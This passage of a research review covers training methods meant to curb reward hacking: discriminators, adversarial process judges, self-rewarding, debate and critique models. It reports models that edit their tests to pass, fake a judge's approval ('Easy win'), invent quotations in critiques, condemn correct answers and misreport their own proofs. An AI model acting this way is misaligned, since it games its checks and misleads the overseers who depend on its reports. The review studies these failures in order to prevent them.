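Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, report a similar failure on a different task. They trained a model to continue transcripts of real meetings while a discriminator learned to rank what people had actually said above several of the model's attempts. When they used a fixed reward model or a frozen discriminator instead, the model exploited it and training collapsed.

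With retraining, the model's average win rate in human comparisons was 0.66 for usefulness and 0.70 for human-likeness, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for a model trained only to imitate the transcripts. The real continuations did better than both. But Huang and colleagues couldn't get ordinary PPO or DPO to converge on this task either, so the collapse may partly reflect how hard the task is to train. They say retraining lets the reward adapt to new shortcuts, but they don't claim it is guaranteed to eliminate them.

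### Adding a discriminator to another reward

A discriminator can also supplement a reward that measures only part of the goal. For instance, unit tests show whether a program works but not whether a repair has needlessly rewritten it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied the two signals:

reward = c × D

Here c is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the probability the discriminator assigns to the output being a reference. A failed output gets zero reward however natural it looks, so the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass.

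In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters repaired faulty Python programs. When the tests alone determined the reward, it learned to rewrite whole programs, against its instructions. With the discriminator, its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the level it reached with the tests alone, and its edits were about as small as those of human programmers.

In another task, the model had to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54, and return both its solution and the file that tested it. An obvious way to cheat was to edit the test to earn the reward. When the reward depended on the test alone, the cheating rate exceeded 96%, and KL penalties of two strengths didn't prevent this. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

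The references in this task came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them also contained cheating. If every passing answer from the policy contained cheating, the best discriminator would give cheating a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09, and an honest solution a score close to 1. If only 10% of passing answers did, both kinds would score 0.5. A perfect discriminator would therefore stop discouraging cheating once the policy's rate fell to 10%, the same as in the references. The measured rate was well below 10%, so this calculation doesn't fully explain the result. During training, cheating rose briefly around the 30th update and then fell almost to zero, which fits Damani and colleagues' explanation that the discriminator had learned to recognise cheating as a sign that an answer came from the model.

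They slowed the discriminator in several ways. They trained it alone for 20 updates, then updated it only when its accuracy on the newest outputs fell below 80%. Half of its training outputs were recent, and the other half were a random sample of all the earlier ones. The old samples make it harder for the policy to return to an exploit that the discriminator would otherwise stop detecting, although in a GAN such samples can mislead the discriminator about the current generator.

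*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to keep a model's output varied. The model plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Its main reward came from learned models that rate how well the chords fit the melody, and it learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

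The researchers therefore added the reward from generative adversarial imitation learning, −ln(1 − D), with a discriminator that receives only the chords. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator after every fifth one. After that, they updated it only when this extra reward had averaged more than 1 (a D of about 0.63) over the last three policy updates. They updated the discriminator 67 times during 1,000 policy updates.

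In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord progressions.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| With double weight on the discriminator | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Human-composed music | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Across three training runs, diversity improved by much more than the variation between runs, but harmony improved by only about as much as that variation. Twelve experienced musicians said the new system adapted faster and gave them more control than the earlier one. Their ratings don't show what the discriminator contributed, because the new system also had more training data and a bonus for varied actions, and the musicians didn't try a version without the discriminator.

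The discriminator couldn't replace simple rules either. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties for silence, repetition and malformed output, the model went back to exploiting its reward and produced invalid chord sequences.

### Training a judge on deliberate mistakes

The discriminators above learn from the errors the proposer happens to make. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a second model to produce errors that a step-by-step judge would miss. This generator rewrites a correct step from a worked maths solution. A program then compares the new step's names, numbers and order of operations with the original solution to decide whether the step is still correct.

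The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 if it writes a wrong step that the judge accepts, 0 if the judge catches the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two take turns, with five updates each. Half of the judge's examples are original steps, and half come from current and past versions of the generator.

To prevent cycling, each update also uses the previous gradient:

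z ← z − η (2F(z) − F(z_previous))

Here z stands for the weights of both models, η is the step size, and F(z) gives each model's own gradient. In the earlier example with V = xy and a step size of 0.1, two players who moved at the same time got 0.5% further from the solution each round, whereas with this rule they get about 0.5% closer. In the maths experiments, replacing this rule with ordinary updates lowered accuracy by about six points.

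Juneja and colleagues used the finished judge to choose between candidate steps while other models solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, but the individual scores they list give an average gain of about 2.3 points. They also used the judge as a reward for reinforcement learning. On a standard set of maths problems, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 76.8% before this training. It reached 80.0% when the reward depended on the final answer, 83.0% when the reward came from the earlier process reward model and 86.8% when it came from the judge.

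These gains were in accuracy against known answers, so the policy can't have achieved them merely by exploiting the judge. Tiwari and colleagues' policies had exploited process reward models until they solved almost no problems, but those experiments used a much smaller model that could earn little reward through correct solutions.

The judge still accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series that doesn't alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator rarely makes this kind of mistake, which would mean the judge got little practice at catching it.

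### What a comparison with references leaves out

A discriminator rewards output for resembling its examples, whether or not the output is good. In the bug-fixing experiment, a model trained on the discriminator's score alone made small, human-looking edits but repaired no more programs than before. A discriminator can learn the typical size of an edit from examples more easily than it can learn whether an edit is correct. It also has difficulty detecting a false date written in the teacher's style if it hasn't learned the true one, and GAD's discriminator starts with only what the student has learned.

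Which features of human examples the policy learns to match depends on what the discriminator receives. When Damani and colleagues applied their method to short stories, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. They had to give the discriminator summaries of plot, tone and style instead. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the policy's stories then won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%. Stories from a model trained only on a language model's verdicts won slightly more often, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

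Retraining also makes the score useless as a record of progress. As the student improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, so the same answer may score lower later in training. The reward can stay flat whether or not the student is improving, so measuring progress requires a separate test. Retraining the discriminator also makes the student's training less stable, and Damani and colleagues say their precautions reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

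Finally, someone has to supply the references. GAD used 200,000 answers from a stronger model, and the bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 human repairs. If nobody can yet do a task well, the discriminator has no good references to compare the model's answers with.

### Judges that change without outside information

Some methods update the judge without new references or labels. They can still improve the model for a while, because a model doesn't always use everything it has learned. But they offer no obvious way to correct an error that the model and the judge share.

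In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They trained it with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model writing and scoring the answers. People supplied only the few thousand examples used at the start. Over three models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and the model's judgments agreed slightly more often with human rankings. The average answer also more than doubled in length, and a language model judged the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better answers.

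Majority voting is a simpler kind of self-judgment for questions with short answers. The model answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of 60 questions out of 100. On each of the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, so its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% even though training added no new information, but the model now never answers those 40 questions correctly.

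In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on majority votes among its own answers. At first, this improved the model's maths about as much as training on the correct answers did. With longer training, performance collapsed because the model learned to give the same answer to every question, which earned just as much reward. Taking the votes from an earlier, frozen version of the model avoided the collapse, so updating the judge caused it in this case. Yue and Vance's successful use of majority answers also relied on samples from the untrained model.

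Moral questions usually have no agreed answer to check against. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, for 56 judgments in all. Because the model was its own judge, the judge changed with every update.

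| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, using words such as "must" and "should" more often, but neither its moral judgment nor its ability to judge arguments improved. On pairs of human-written arguments that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people 82% of the time both times. But the share of pairs it left undecided, mostly because its preference changed with the order of presentation, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

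De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't train a version with a fixed judge, so the decline may come from rewarding persuasive argument rather than from self-judgment. With four worked examples in the original model's prompt, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, so the gain in consistency didn't require training.

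## Critics that write out what is wrong with an answer

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it never checks the step that contains the mistake. In one of Wang's maths problems, for example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. An instruction to redo that sum might have changed the verdict, because checking one step is easier than searching a whole solution for errors. A *critique model* is a language model that writes out what is wrong with an answer. Many papers call it a critic, but unlike the critic in actor-critic methods, it doesn't predict future reward.

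Training with a critique model usually has three parts:

1. The generator writes an answer to a question.
2. The critique model receives the question and the answer, and writes an objection.
3. The judge receives all of this text and decides whether the answer is correct.

If the verdict is a number r between 0 and 1, the generator gets a reward of r and the critique model gets 1 − r. Researchers call this arrangement *debate*. The judge can stay frozen because the critique model changes instead. When the generator begins to exploit one of the judge's errors, the critique model can earn reward by pointing the error out. Unlike a discriminator, the critique model doesn't need reference answers. But the only ground truth in the loop is what the judge can check for itself, so debate works only if valid objections sway the judge more than false ones.

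### From debate to trained critique models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each debater disputes one part of the other's argument, until they disagree about a claim that the judge can check directly. Irving and his colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle questions far too hard to answer alone. In 2020, Barnes described how a dishonest debater can break an argument into so many plausible steps that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the flaw.

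Other researchers used critiques to help human judges. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to describe problems in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also described bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

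In *prover-verifier games*, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, the opponent is a prover that writes wrong solutions instead of critiques. A small verifier learns to tell these from correct solutions, while a second prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier became harder to fool, and people found the correct solutions easier to check.

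In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win. They found no such improvement when a single model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

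### Google DeepMind's debate training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to answer and to critique, using a different prompt for each role. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

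The judge voted eight times on each answer, and r was the share of votes in the generator's favour. The generator and the critique model could both reason privately before writing, but the judge received only their visible text. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train the debaters.

The judge's reliability was measured with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the generator learns to write more persuasively but its answers get no better, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward would then rise from 0.75 to 0.95, while the coefficient would fall to 0.15.

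In the experiment, when the model trained against the judge alone, its accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With the critique model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critique model closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on correct answers. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

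The size of the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge-only version three times, debate four times and training on correct answers once. They estimated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because they had treated several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's answers, so slower training may explain some of the delay before any decline.

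Without an opponent, the generator learned to add text that imitated the judge or the absent critique model. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that the secretary typed letter 8 before it. The generator assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might also arrive later or might already be finished. The real judge accepted the generator's answer, which also included imaginary approval from the opponent and the judge, and the words "Easy win".

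With debate, the generator didn't develop this habit, although it still took shortcuts. The critique model learned to identify skipped steps and unjustified claims. In one case, it pointed out that a solution's minimum depended on a value the variables could never reach. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. The critique model also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Most runs prompted it to confirm correct answers, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on getting answers rejected.

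### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, the critique model learned to write longer and longer objections. Because the judge favoured long arguments, the critique model soon won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, that has the same title as the paper. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong answers almost the same score, so the generator has little to learn from.

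Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critique model has an advantage because it writes second and can adapt its objection to the answer, whereas the generator has to write an answer that survives any objection. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits prevented the collapse, but at 150 words the critique model used more bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

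A length limit also restricts honest criticism, since 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The researchers believe that players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Anyone using debate therefore still needs to know how the judge can fail. The researchers had to find the judge's preference for length and design a rule around it.

They also tested a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critique model then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and these tactics often worked. Letting the generator write a rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttals were also full of bold text and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. With the stronger judge, adding a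 rebuttal made no difference.

It is less clear whether the critique model has to train alongside the generator. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critique model did no better than the judge alone. But they cite a 2026 experiment in which Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs. Adding critiques improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising them brought little further improvement.

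### An experiment in which the judge got worse

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained models to debate maths problems. The generator's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than without a critique model. But the judge became much less reliable, because the critique model learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In four-turn debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

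A generator's answers can become more accurate even as the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Given exaggerated critiques, it accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 87% to 45%. But the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers grows from 0.10 to 0.30. A policy gradient depends on this difference, because the baseline cancels any change that affects all answers equally.

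Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critique model that lies, partly because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critique model to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible whether or not it is sound. However, false critiques are harmless only if right and wrong answers still get clearly different scores. DeepMind's runs without a word limit show that this difference can disappear.

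The two projects differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to AIME; the generator got over a third wrong at first | Harder part of MATH, a standard set; the generator could already solve most |
| Model in both roles | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
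| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last turn | Critique model, or generator if there is a rebuttal | Critique model |
| Evidence | Four debate runs | One random seed |

The share of wrong answers affects what the critique model can learn. If the generator is nearly always right, honest criticism seldom wins, so most of the available reward comes from false objections. Kenton and colleagues emphasise this, and also point out that Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to make the problems harder for it.

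Critique length probably matters at least as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, and DeepMind's critique model also exploited the judge when it could write at length. The judge's strength can't explain everything, because Wells and colleagues found the same tactics with the stronger Qwen judge, although the tactics developed more slowly. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

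Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate without training and identified two conditions it must meet to help. The critique model must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique's claims instead of repeating them. A judge that is swayed by harsh language fails the second condition, however capable the critique model is.

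### Rewarding critiques for being accurate

Debate rewards a critique for lowering the judge's score, even when the answer is right. Developers could instead reward the critique model for reaching the correct verdict. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critique model in two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, so a model that can recognise an error may still be unable to persuade a judge of it.

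Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided the need for persuasion by using one model, the *verifier*, as both critique model and judge. It lists the problems in a mathematical proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If their score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

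R = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on the written criticism. Suppose a proof omits a minor case, so the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier still earns the full reward of 1 if it misses the omission, reports an algebra mistake that isn't there, and also gives the proof 0.5.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second check. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's written analyses, and a *meta-verifier* learned from their ratings to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Training then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented mistake could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in scoring accuracy. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so some of the rise could come from analyses that exploit it.

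The verifier then trained a generator to write proofs. The generator also had to assess its own work, because earlier versions tended to call their proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Leaving out a check on format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verification finds the generator's analysis sound. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, but earns nothing if the generator rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

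As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training labels. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check the problems it reported. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses held up, the proof received that lowest score. If none of the analyses found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

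Repeated checks catch errors that the verifier detects only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, every analysis will miss it, the process will label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn the same mistake. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but this comparison would reveal the problem only if it included the kinds of errors the verifier misses.

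Experts also graded the final proofs. With extensive search and repeated revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that the verifier rewarded real mathematical progress, but they don't show how much the second check contributed.

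### Rewarding critiques for improving the answer

Stories and research reports have no correct answer to score a critique against. A developer can instead give the critique to the generator and reward the critique model if the revision is better. But a capable model may improve its work on a second attempt regardless of the critique.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model on the writing test WritingBench. The table shows how much the model's average score improved after one revision, before any training of the generator.

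| Feedback the generator received | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique written for another text | 0.55 |
| A critique from a model rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| A critique from a model trained with their method | 2.78 |

Nearly half of the 2.11-point improvement would therefore have occurred without any critique. Kim and colleagues' method, TAIScore, tries to reward only the improvement due to the critique. A 120-billion-parameter language model reads the instruction, the original text, the critique and the revision. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator follows the advice and whether that weakness improves, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The critique model writes four critiques of the same text, and GRPO makes those with higher scores more likely.

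The best critique also depends on the generator. In tests before training, larger models wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but on average these barely improved a given generator's revisions. Larger generators gained more from the same critiques. Kim and colleagues therefore trained critique models for particular generators and compared how much each one helped the 8-billion-parameter generator. They trained that generator with DPO to favor its improved revisions over its original texts. Its score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with the critique model trained for it, and to 75.08 and 74.62 with those trained for two smaller generators.

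The researchers then alternated between training the two models for three rounds, so that the critique model could adapt as the generator improved. This raised the score to 76.72. In a small blind comparison, three people preferred the alternating version's texts for 36 of 50 prompts and the single-round version's for five. Most of the others were ties.

Checking all three steps makes it harder for the critique model to earn credit for an unrelated improvement, but a frozen judge still decides what counts as an improvement. In a test, a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best critique as the judge for 89.5% of the prompts. This reduces the concern that the scores reflect preferences specific to one judge, but both models may favor features such as length or ornate wording. If they do, the critique model could learn to ask for those features, and the generator could raise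 its score by adding them. Unlike in debate, neither the critique model nor the generator would be rewarded for exposing a flaw in the revision that the judge had missed.
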